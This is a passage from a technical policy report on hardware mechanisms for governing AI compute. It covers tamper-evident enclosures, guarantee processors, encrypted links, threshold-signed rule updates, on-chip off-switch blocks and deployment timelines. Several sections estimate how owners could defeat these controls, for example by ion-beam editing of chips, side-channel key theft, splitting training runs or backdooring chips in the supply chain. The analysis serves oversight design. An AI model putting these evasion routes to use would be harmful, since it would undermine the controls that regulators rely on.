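Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. For an H100 priced at $30,000, that would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. The real allowance per chip would be somewhat larger, because the percentages apply to the cost of the whole data center, but it would have to cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure, any changes to the cooling, and the effects of failures and false alarms.

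Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be infrequent but set no target, though the cost limits suggest one. If one enclosure in a thousand permanently disabled its contents by mistake each year, the owner would lose about 0.4% of the accelerators in four years. That is between a fifth and two-fifths of a 1–2% cost limit. At one in a hundred, the loss would be almost 4%, which would fit only within the two higher limits.

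Permanently sealed racks look too expensive for the lower cost limits. The 6% of spare accelerators in the optimistic case exceeds what Petrie and Aarne expect regulated companies to accept, even if part of it replaces normal spending on repairs. Three spares per rack and a supervised opening each year would add about 4%, leaving very little of the 5% limit for the enclosure. Sealing trays or individual accelerators instead avoids most of this cost because operators can replace the whole unit, although replacing a sealed tray with one failed GPU would also remove three working ones.

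## What the enclosure leaves to the processor and the chip

An intact enclosure shows only that nobody has interfered with the hardware inside it. A developer could train a prohibited model in a sealed rack for six months, and inspectors would find no damage to the enclosure. To learn what the accelerators computed, inspectors need records from inside the rack. The enclosure makes those records harder to falsify, but other parts of the system have to produce them.

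One accelerator's records would not be enough because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, whatever larger job it belongs to. The 2025 flexHEG design therefore uses guarantee processors that follow data from one accelerator to the next. The table shows how the design divides the work.

| Task | Who or what does it | What it depends on |
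|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach, erasing keys and, in some versions, disabling the accelerator | Enclosure | Sensors and power that the owner cannot switch off unnoticed |
| Running the AI computation | Accelerator | Correct execution, which the guarantee processor can spot-check |
| Supplying memory contents and usage counts | Accelerator | Accurate reporting by a chip with a secret design |
| Recording and blocking data | Guarantee processor, through the interlock | A position on the data path |
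| Checking rules and signing statements | Guarantee processor | Sound firmware and a secret key |
| Encrypting data that leaves the enclosure | Guarantee processor and encryption hardware | Secure exchange of keys |
| Writing rules and approving updates | States or regulators | Agreement among them |
| Checking factories and inspecting devices | Outside inspectors | Access and a register of chips |
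| Judging what people do with the results | Regulators and intelligence agencies | Information from outside the chip |

No part of the hardware can determine a user's intent. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user searching for software vulnerabilities. The device cannot detect whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor has to satisfy an owner and a governing authority that may distrust each other. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wants owners to be confident that the hardware will never secretly expose or alter their data, whatever future updates contain. The authority should be equally confident that it can stop prohibited computations, even if the owner has covert help from a foreign government.

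Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be small and simple, which would make audits easier. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough memory for months of logs. Its signatures should ideally withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

The guarantee processor also has to be fast enough to check some of the accelerator's work. In the method that Petrie and Aarne recommend for ambitious research, the developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample of the declared operations and checks whether it gets the same results as the accelerator. They suggest a processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to keep up with one of that GPU's 192 main processing units.

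If the guarantee processor repeated a random 1/192 of the operations, the probability that *m* false declarations would all escape detection would be (191/192)^*m*. About 440 false declarations would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. Spot checks look promising because a large training run involves far more operations than that, but the calculation assumes that the guarantee processor receives the real inputs and outputs, and that nobody can predict which operations it will repeat.

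A limit on the computation used to train a model shows how the processors would cooperate. Petrie and Aarne's counting method works as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then restarts it.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number and starts counting the accelerator's operations from zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator that could have contributed to that data.
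4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

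The method is only as accurate as the count on each accelerator. That count could come from the accelerator's own performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. The guarantee processor therefore still relies partly on a chip that auditors may not be able to examine.

### How the interlock works

The interlock puts the guarantee processor on the path that data takes to and from the accelerator. In the ideal design there is no other path, and the data goes through these steps:

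1. Encrypted data reaches the enclosure. The interlock decrypts it and checks that it came from an approved device.
2. The data waits in a buffer, where the guarantee processor can read it along with the attached log.
3. The guarantee processor updates its records and checks the rules. If the computation would break one, the interlock withholds the data.
4. Otherwise the data goes to the accelerator, which does its work and sends the output back to the buffer.
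5. The guarantee processor attaches the new log. The interlock encrypts the output for its approved recipients and sends it out.

Withholding data stops a prohibited computation without damaging anything. The *flex HEGs memo* had already suggested in 2024 routing the accelerator's instructions through such a checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne add that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so it should be easier to adapt to chips from companies that won't share their designs.

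The interlock's main drawback is that it has to keep up with all the traffic passing through it, so faster accelerators may need a faster interlock. A simpler version would only read the buffer and leave the encryption to other hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the interlock on the accelerator die, on a small chip beside it, in the high-bandwidth memory or in a separate network device. Traffic is heaviest close to the die, where space is also tightest.

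### Retrofitting the network card

For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Data going to other racks already passes through it. Modern NICs can handle up to 800 gigabits a second and have programmable processors and encryption hardware. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards to keep customers' virtual machines separate.

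Operators can replace one company's NIC with another's, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. An outside group could therefore develop an interlock without redesigning the GPU. The group would still need data center operators to cooperate, and the largest already have their own network management and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

A NIC can monitor which devices an accelerator communicates with over the wider network, how much data they exchange and, before encryption, the data itself. This gives a good view of a training run spread across many racks. Servers also connect to a separate network for storage and the internet, and the NICs on that network would need interlocks too, or data could enter unrecorded.

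NVLink traffic travels between GPUs through separate switches, so the NIC does not record it. All 72 GPUs in an NVL72 could work on one job, and the NIC would record only what entered and left the rack. A NIC interlock could still help to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but it could easily miss prohibited fine-tuning or a small experiment. With each GPU running continuously at 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, Petrie and Aarne's figure for the H100, a rack would need 22 years to perform 10^26 operations but only 81 days to perform 10^24. Blackwell GPUs are faster, so the real times would be shorter.

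The NIC could fill some of this gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly. But the data would pass through several other components on the way, and a skilled attacker might replace it with false data. In April 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing features also blocked such reads by other companies' devices.

The enclosure has to contain the NIC and its connection to the accelerator, or the owner could replace the NIC with an ordinary one. A rack enclosure has drawbacks for security and repair, but it suits this design better than a tray enclosure because NVLink traffic leaves the tray by a route the NIC can't monitor or encrypt.

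### Encrypting data at the boundary

The owner controls the cables outside the enclosure and could tap them or connect other equipment to them. Reading the traffic might reveal a model's weights, and altering it might reduce the operation count attached to the data. FlexHEG devices therefore encrypt data before it leaves the enclosure and add a code that reveals any change. They can also limit the size of a cluster by giving the decryption keys only to certain accelerators, an approach similar to the fixed sets in the 2024 RAND paper.

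Petrie and Aarne use slow public-key encryption to deliver the keys and much faster symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one key, for the main traffic. The devices exchange keys before a job begins:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor uses this plan to list the devices it will send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a governing body that must approve the connections or from a list stored on the device.
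4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it. Only that recipient has the private key needed to decrypt the copy.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key, checks for approval if the rules require it, and loads the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

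A governing body that approves connections would learn the layout of every cluster before work began. This might reassure rival states, but the stored list would give owners more privacy.

AI jobs often send the same data to many devices, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who compromises one recipient could use the stolen keys to read everything its senders transmit with those keys and to impersonate the senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of earlier messages. This would expose an impostor, but it wouldn't keep the data secret.

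Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, roughly 50 for the encryption and 25 for the code that detects changes. On an H100 performing 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, the share of computing power needed to encrypt *B* bytes a second is:

75*B* / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
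| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| PCIe link to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes a second, but their answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second. All three figures are rough, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better.

By this estimate, a rack enclosure also has an advantage, because only the relatively slow network traffic would need encryption. An enclosure boundary between the accelerator and its memory would require the most encryption. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic, though this adds some delay. As of April 2025, NVIDIA had suggested that Blackwell might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details.

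If full encryption would require too many resources, devices could authenticate a random sample of data blocks and send the rest unprotected. An attacker wouldn't know which blocks the recipient would check. If the recipient checked one in 100, an attacker who altered 230 blocks would have a 90% chance of being caught, but one who altered a single block would have only a 1% chance. Anyone tapping the cable could also read the data, so this method does not keep model weights secret.

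### Who can change the rules

Rules will need updating as AI changes and people find bugs, but an owner who could install any firmware could remove the rules entirely. Each guarantee processor therefore stores the public keys of *n* approvers, probably major states or groups of states, and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Major changes could require more signatures than small adjustments, and an update could change the list of approvers.

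With seven approvers and a threshold of five, a thief would need five keys to authorise a false update, while three approvers could block a genuine one. If *k* of *n* approvers must sign, blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few). A higher threshold makes abuse harder but also makes necessary changes easier to block. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approver must sign, so the one most willing to accept risk effectively decides how strict the rules can be.

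Owners might ignore an update they dislike, so each version would expire after a period such as three months. The device would then lock or fall back on a restrictive set of basic rules. But expiry would also mean that one approver could shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign a new version. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse.

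Aarne and Petrie's solution is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current version. But some approvers might then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centers. To prevent this, each approver's signing key could be inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting versions, though the details still need research.

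Dalrymple suggests updating the rules as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. The updates could arrive over a one-way link that lets no data out. A ten-minute cycle would be much faster than a three-month one, but if accelerators stopped whenever an update was late, a brief communications fault could halt a data center.

Dalrymple also wants approvers to be able to rule out certain future updates permanently, so that owners need not fear later surveillance. Two months after that talk, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded in their overview that this was probably infeasible for early devices. The designers would need a precise definition of a forbidden update and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Until someone solves this problem, owners have to trust that enough approvers will refuse to sign an abusive update.

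### Why the processor cannot trigger the tamper response

The guarantee processor regularly receives files and network traffic from outside, so an attacker may be able to reach it without touching the enclosure. If the processor could also trigger the self-disabling mechanism, an attacker with a firmware flaw or enough stolen approver keys might be able to destroy every accelerator in a country. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper system separate from the processor.

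The tamper system still has to erase the guarantee processor's keys, so the two must have some connection. Presumably the signal would travel only from the tamper system to the processor. An attacker who took control of the processor could still stop the accelerator from working, but the accelerator would be undamaged, and the owner might recover it with corrected firmware.

This separation means nobody can remotely order a stolen accelerator to destroy itself. Such an order would be unreliable anyway, because whoever holds the accelerator can block incoming messages. Authorities can instead refuse to renew the accelerator's licence, as in the firmware-only schemes of 2024.

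### Attacks that leave the enclosure intact

Firmware flaws remain a threat however strong the enclosure is. Proposed defences include publishing the code, paying outsiders to find bugs, forcing owners to install fixes, and proving mathematically that the code meets its specification (formal verification).

Dalrymple argues that HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that software can be free of exploitable bugs, and expects AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce. Such proofs seem realistic for a small guarantee processor, but verifying all the software around an accelerator would be much more work. A physical fault attack can still make a proven program go wrong, and Dalrymple is less certain that designers can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

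Badly specified rules are harder to fix, because even perfect firmware would enforce the wrong thing. Suppose the rules limit each training run to 10^26 operations. A developer could stop at the limit, disguise the results as ordinary training data and use them to start a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's certification or a delay before anyone could use outside data. With a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations this way.

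A developer could also train several models that each stay within the limit and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting lower limits to account for this and requiring developers to report the purpose of each model, so that regulators could notice many similar runs. If the rules depend on software that classifies workloads, developers might learn to disguise prohibited workloads. Regulators could run improved versions of the software on old logs, which might deter developers who fear being caught later.

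A thief who stole a device's signing key could sign false statements about what that device had computed. The enclosure erases the key if someone breaks in, but it may not stop a thief from working out the key from small variations in the processor's timing or power use. Petrie and Aarne therefore want cryptographic hardware that does not leak information in this way.

If a thief stole one approver's key, the remaining approvers could replace it through an update, provided they still had enough votes. Lost keys are also dangerous, because losing three in the five-of-seven example would block all approvals. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys among its open questions.

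Someone could also build a backdoor into the guarantee processor before it enters an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They want experts from rival states to examine the reason for every design choice, and they would lock factory equipment to produce only the approved processor. Inspectors could then compare detailed images of randomly chosen chips with the published design.

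Rival blocs could also each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. But one faulty or malicious processor could then disable a working accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's alternative is to use three processors and follow the majority. The component that compares their outputs would still need an enclosure that everyone trusts.

Finally, someone could steal accelerators before a factory puts them in enclosures. The interim report proposes pairing each accelerator with its own guarantee processor but doesn't specify how. The accelerator could permanently store the processor's public key, send the processor a new random number at each startup, and run only if the processor returned that number with a valid signature.

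The accelerator would have to leave the chip factory already locked, or a thief could take it before it was paired with the guarantee processor. The accelerator's designer would also have to build in the check and protect it against fault attacks. If the guarantee processor failed, the accelerator would be useless unless someone could authorise a replacement.

Existing GPUs do not have this check, so anyone retrofitting them would have to rely on supply-chain security. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-evident shipments, observers from each major bloc at the factories, and a register that inspectors use to confirm that owners still have their chips. For future accelerators, Dalrymple would put the guarantee processor on the same die, while later proposals spread many small security blocks across the chip. Either design would leave no unrestricted accelerators to steal from the factory, provided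 the chip could not run with those circuits disabled.

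## Proposals from late 2025 and 2026 to build tamper protection into the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an accelerator chip. Each block performs a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as addition or routing data, and stops unless it has recently received permission. The chip's owner could not simply remove this lock, and would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas Petrie's earlier firmware licence could fail at a single point.

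### How the blocks authorise use

The blocks are off by default, since a shutdown signal might never reach a stolen chip. Authorisation works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and does no work.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
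4. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops again.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. For a million chips over five years, Petrie estimates 36 trillion licences and a chance of about 10^-25 that a new nonce matches an earlier one. (The licence total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, although the printed calculation uses 1,000.) The chip's controller needs little protection, because an altered licence will fail the check. The blocks also contain no secret worth stealing, since nobody can make licences with the public key.

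To issue two licences a day to every block on a million chips, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 a second. Licences that last for days would keep the chips working through a network failure, but not through a power cut, because the blocks lose their allowances when the power goes off. After a blackout, a data center would need new licences before it could compute anything.

The nonces also have to leave the building, which may worry owners who keep their machines offline. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each total 160 kilobytes per chip.

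### Size and state of development

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built compact versions of this circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie gives no estimate of power use. The signature check would run only a few times a day, so it should use little energy. The allowance counter would be active during every operation and could slow the chip if it were badly placed. Petrie suggests putting the blocks in parts of the chip with timing slack.

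*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget once designers add glitch detectors and defences against attackers who measure power use. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the H100's total. Using only 1,000 blocks would bring this back to 0.5% but make physical attacks much easier.

Petrie's paper reports no prototype or simulation. The signature circuits and random number generators exist separately, but putting thousands of them into an accelerator could complicate its physical layout. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both embedded off-switches and flexHEG as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

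### The attacks that remain

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The design is mainly meant to withstand a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version would also withstand a state that attacks its chips openly.

Petrie notes that the most common type of focused ion beam machine is too coarse to edit the smallest features on current accelerators. The table shows what it would cost to defeat just over half the blocks on each chip if an attacker could rent a sufficiently precise machine for $100 an hour and each block took an hour to defeat. It also shows how many chips would survive if each alteration had a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the chip.

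| Blocks per chip | Cost per chip | Cost for 10,000 chips | Chips that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About $50,000 | About $500 million | 61% |
| 10,000 | About $500,000 | About $5 billion | 0.7% |

Under these assumptions, the attacker could afford to treat 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, but not chips with 10,000 blocks. Automation could reduce the cost considerably. An attacker might also need to defeat fewer blocks than Petrie expects, because manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty cores switched off. If a chip can work around a locked section in the same way, part of it may be useful while many blocks remain locked.

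Thousands of blocks don't protect a chip against a weakness they all share. A flaw in the block's logic or a stolen signing key could reduce the cost of unlocking each additional chip to almost nothing. FlexHEG's approvers could replace a stolen key through an update, but the public key in Petrie's main design is part of the circuit and cannot change. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign. The keys also need backups, because chips would permanently stop working if their authoriser lost its keys.

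Someone could also write software that avoids the protected parts of the chip, or add a backdoor before manufacture. To guard against such software, Petrie proposes auditing the layout and ensuring that every data path passes through several blocks. To detect backdoors, inspectors would take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor could affect an entire production run, while editing thousands of chips individually would not be worth the cost.

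Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip so that one discovery could not unlock them all. One kind replaces the random number with a counter in antifuse memory, which would need about 2,000 bits to support daily licences for five years. This kind's weakness is that writing those bits depends on a voltage source outside the block.

Another kind of block uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a licence has to contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all might know half the bits, and would need about 2^25 guesses to forge a licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year. That estimate is for an average request, but some requests would by chance be mostly for bits the attacker already knew, so these blocks would also need a limit on how often they could make a new request.

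### Embedded blocks compared with an enclosure

| Issue | Embedded off-switch | Secure enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure | Thousands of separate checks, but with shared keys and designs | One barrier, often with one guarantee processor inside |
| Existing accelerators | Cannot be added | Possible, especially around a tray or rack |
| Cooling | Adds no barrier | Heat has to pass through or around the barrier |
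| Repair | Technicians can open the machine, but each restart needs new licences | Operators replace the sealed unit or open it under supervision |
| Model weights and other secrets | No protection | Can erase keys when someone breaks in |
| Chip designer's help | Essential | Essential for a chip-sized enclosure, less so for a rack |

For treaty verification, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours an enclosed guarantee processor, because designers can concentrate their defences on one barrier instead of protecting blocks all over the chip. For near-term domestic regulation, it suggests adapting the performance counters that accelerators already have. That would be cheap, but the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

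This preference makes sense for verification, since Petrie's basic block only controls whether the chip may run and keeps no record of what it computed. Petrie suggests that later versions could approve particular workloads and sign a log of the work done. The blocks would then need secret signing keys, which could be stolen, whereas the basic block holds no secrets.

Embedded blocks look better suited than secure enclosures to enforcement against a state that has left a treaty. An unlicensed chip is already locked, so it doesn't need a battery during shipping or a sensor that can detect an attack in time. A false alarm cannot destroy the chip, though a faulty block could still stop legitimate work. Embedded blocks can also be combined with secure enclosures, which Petrie lists among the extra defences against physical tampering.

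### AMD's protection die

In November 2026, the chip company AMD announced the Versal tamper-resistant (TR) devices, a commercial product with tamper protection inside the package. According to *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, an AMD press release reprinted by TechPowerUp, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors to the back of the main compute die. This protection die covers the entire back and detects physical attacks. If someone removes or tampers with it, the device will not boot.

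The back of the chip matters because many modern chips are packaged with the wiring facing down. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker with the right equipment can observe working circuits from behind. In September 2026, AMD responded to a researcher's report of such an attack on its older 7-Series chips. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (AMD, 2026) advises customers at high risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or coatings that make the die harder to reach. Two months later, AMD presented the Versal TR devices as a way to reduce the need for separate enclosures.

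AMD's tamper-resistant Versal devices are adaptive chips, which combine ordinary processors and AI circuits with logic that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-center networking and financial technology. The chips can perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of the H100 figure that Petrie and Aarne use. AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so outside laboratories have had no chips to test.

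The product is evidence that a major chip company considers this kind of protection worth manufacturing. It also suggests a way around the cooling problem. Heat leaves a data-center GPU mainly through the back of the silicon, exactly where a protection die would go. Silicon conducts heat well, at roughly 130 watts per metre per degree. In the earlier example of a 700-watt chip, a layer of silicon a tenth of a millimetre thick would add:

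Δ*T* = (700 × 0.0001) / (130 × 0.00082) ≈ 0.7°C

The same thickness of plastic mesh would add more than 400°C. For the 2,300-watt Rubin GPU, the silicon layer would add about 1.1°C. The sensors' heat and the bond between the dies would add to this. AMD's announcement gives no thermal figures. Even so, a silicon sensor seems much more promising than a plastic one for the thin layer between a GPU and its cooler.

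A large accelerator would be harder to cover than a Versal device. NVIDIA's latest GPUs have two large compute dies and several stacks of memory in one package, and protecting the back of one die would leave the others exposed. The connections between dies can also expose data. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who took apart certain older packages could read unencrypted configuration data passing between the dies. AMD offered a mitigation, but an accelerator's designers would have to encrypt or physically protect the connections between its dies from the start.

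Sensors on a chip also have to react before an attacker can stop the chip from working. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* discusses research on another 7-Series chip, in which a sudden voltage drop froze the logic but left the stored data intact. The chip's voltage monitor was too slow to erase the data, so the attacker had unlimited time to extract it. The Versal TR devices have an additional detector for voltage glitches, but AMD's announcement doesn't mention this attack. A flexHEG enclosure should be less vulnerable because its sensors can run on a separate battery.

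AMD says its anti-tamper features are meant to protect intellectual property that customers put in their products. A defence company, for example, might use them to protect a device that an enemy could capture, and would set up the protection itself. On a governed accelerator, a regulator or treaty body, rather than the customer, would need to control the keys and startup rules. It would also need a way to check that AMD had not kept a backdoor for itself.

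### Encryption, destruction and retrofits

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every data link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink, according to VentureBeat. This would make a board or tray enclosure more practical, because its designers would no longer have to add encryption for the fastest traffic leaving it. It also brings commercial hardware closer to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. But encrypted links don't prevent the owner from running a prohibited job.

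AMD has taken a similar approach with another adaptive chip, the Versal Premium Gen 2. According to ServeTheHome, its design accounts for attackers who tap connections on the circuit board or swap network, storage and accelerator cards. AMD's defences include encrypted links and memory.

Researchers have also tested ways to destroy an accelerator if someone tampers with it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes experiments with commercial explosives on NVIDIA's P100, an older data-center GPU. Of eight tests with different arrangements, four clearly destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had little clear effect.

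The abstract's claim that the approach is suitable for immediate deployment seems premature. The experiments tested only the destructive part, which has yet to be connected to advanced tamper sensors. A false alarm would set off an explosion inside a working data center. Owners might also need permits and trained staff, and nobody has yet certified a container that would make the devices safe to ship and handle.

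At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures to prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. The advertisement gives no test results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid depending on trusted chips at all, by putting taps on every cable that carries information between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the cluster's owner would send it to a facility that checks it without revealing it to the auditor. A gateway device would remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small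 engineering team.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise describes a system that could be added to existing AI hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. Guards and inspectors would make sure that the equipment was wired correctly, but would not have to examine the silicon. The design does not rely solely on seals, PUFs or signing keys. Such systems could be much quicker to deploy than new chips, but they would only help verify compliance with a treaty, not enforce it.

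## Development schedules and disputes over feasibility

Retrofits are attractive mainly because new accelerators take years to design, manufacture and install. Forecasts for tamper-protected AI hardware range from one year to almost eight, and much of that spread comes from different definitions of "finished". Unprotected chips could still matter for years after the first working prototype.

### The forecasts side by side

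The table counts each forecast from its month of publication, as if the condition in the second column had held from that month.

| Forecast | Condition | What would be finished | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024: 18 months to 4 years | Leading chip firms do the work | Adequate hardware security for on-chip controls | July 2025 to January 2028 |
| FlexHEG memo, August 2024: end of 2025 | A consolidated research effort | Convincing prototypes | December 2025 |
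| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025: 1–3 years | 2–10 person-years of work | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers | April 2026 to April 2028 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025: 2–4 years | Integration turns out to be easy | A complete flexHEG, added by retrofit or firmware update | April 2027 to April 2029 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025: 3.7–7.9 years | Accelerator makers start work | Built-in flexHEG hardware displaces older chips in frontier AI development | December 2028 to March 2033 |

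Petrie and Aarne also wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose that date because companies were planning to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might still be using the same hardware well after that. The date is based on when flexHEG would be most useful rather than on an estimate of when engineers could finish it. Of the dates in the table, only the early end of the retrofit range meets the goal for a complete system.

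The retrofit estimate comes from a roadmap for an outside research effort costing $10–100 million. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects, and most of their time estimates are in person-years:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate records of what the accelerators compute | About 24 person-years |
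| Automated rule checking | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

The estimated total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. The enclosure accounts for only about 5–11% of this, which seems low for the part whose security is hardest to establish. The enclosure estimate is small because engineers would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras and avoid unproven technology. They would also test the result in realistic conditions and ideally pay outsiders to attack it.

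Petrie and Aarne propose a separate project for any enclosure meant to withstand an openly hostile state. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible. None of the dates in their roadmap applies to it, so "2–4 years" is not an estimate of the wait for a self-disabling enclosure that could enforce a treaty.

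### How long older chips would matter

The longest forecast has two parts. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They then use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, to estimate that an older generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Adding the two gives:

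earliest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

latest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The older chips would remain after that time, but as a small part of a much larger stock. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips installed on a given day would supply about 11% of the total 2.7 years later, and 4% after 3.9 years. If the doubling time rose to 20 months, they would supply about a third of the total after 2.7 years. Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen their estimate. They doubt that the current pace can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

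The count begins when an accelerator maker actively starts work, so every year of delay moves both ends of the range.

| Work starts | Older chips displaced at the earliest | Older chips displaced at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when CNAS published its report | September 2027 | December 2031 |
| August 2024, when the flexHEG memo appeared | April 2028 | July 2032 |
| April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published the estimate | December 2028 | March 2033 |
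| December 2026 | August 2030 | November 2034 |

Petrie and Aarne's 2027 goal only requires flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment. Displacing older chips by the end of that year would have been harder, because accelerator makers would have had to start by about April 2024, a year before the goal was published. If the makers had started in April 2025 and needed one to four years, the first protected chips would have gone on sale between April 2026 and April 2029. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that NVIDIA takes about three years to bring a major design change to market, which would mean April 2028. Built-in hardware was therefore likely to miss the 2027 goal from the outset, so the goal depended on retrofits.

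CNAS's figures lead to similar dates. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester adds CNAS's estimate of a further four years for the hardware to become widespread. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+". A programme starting in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### What researchers had funded and built

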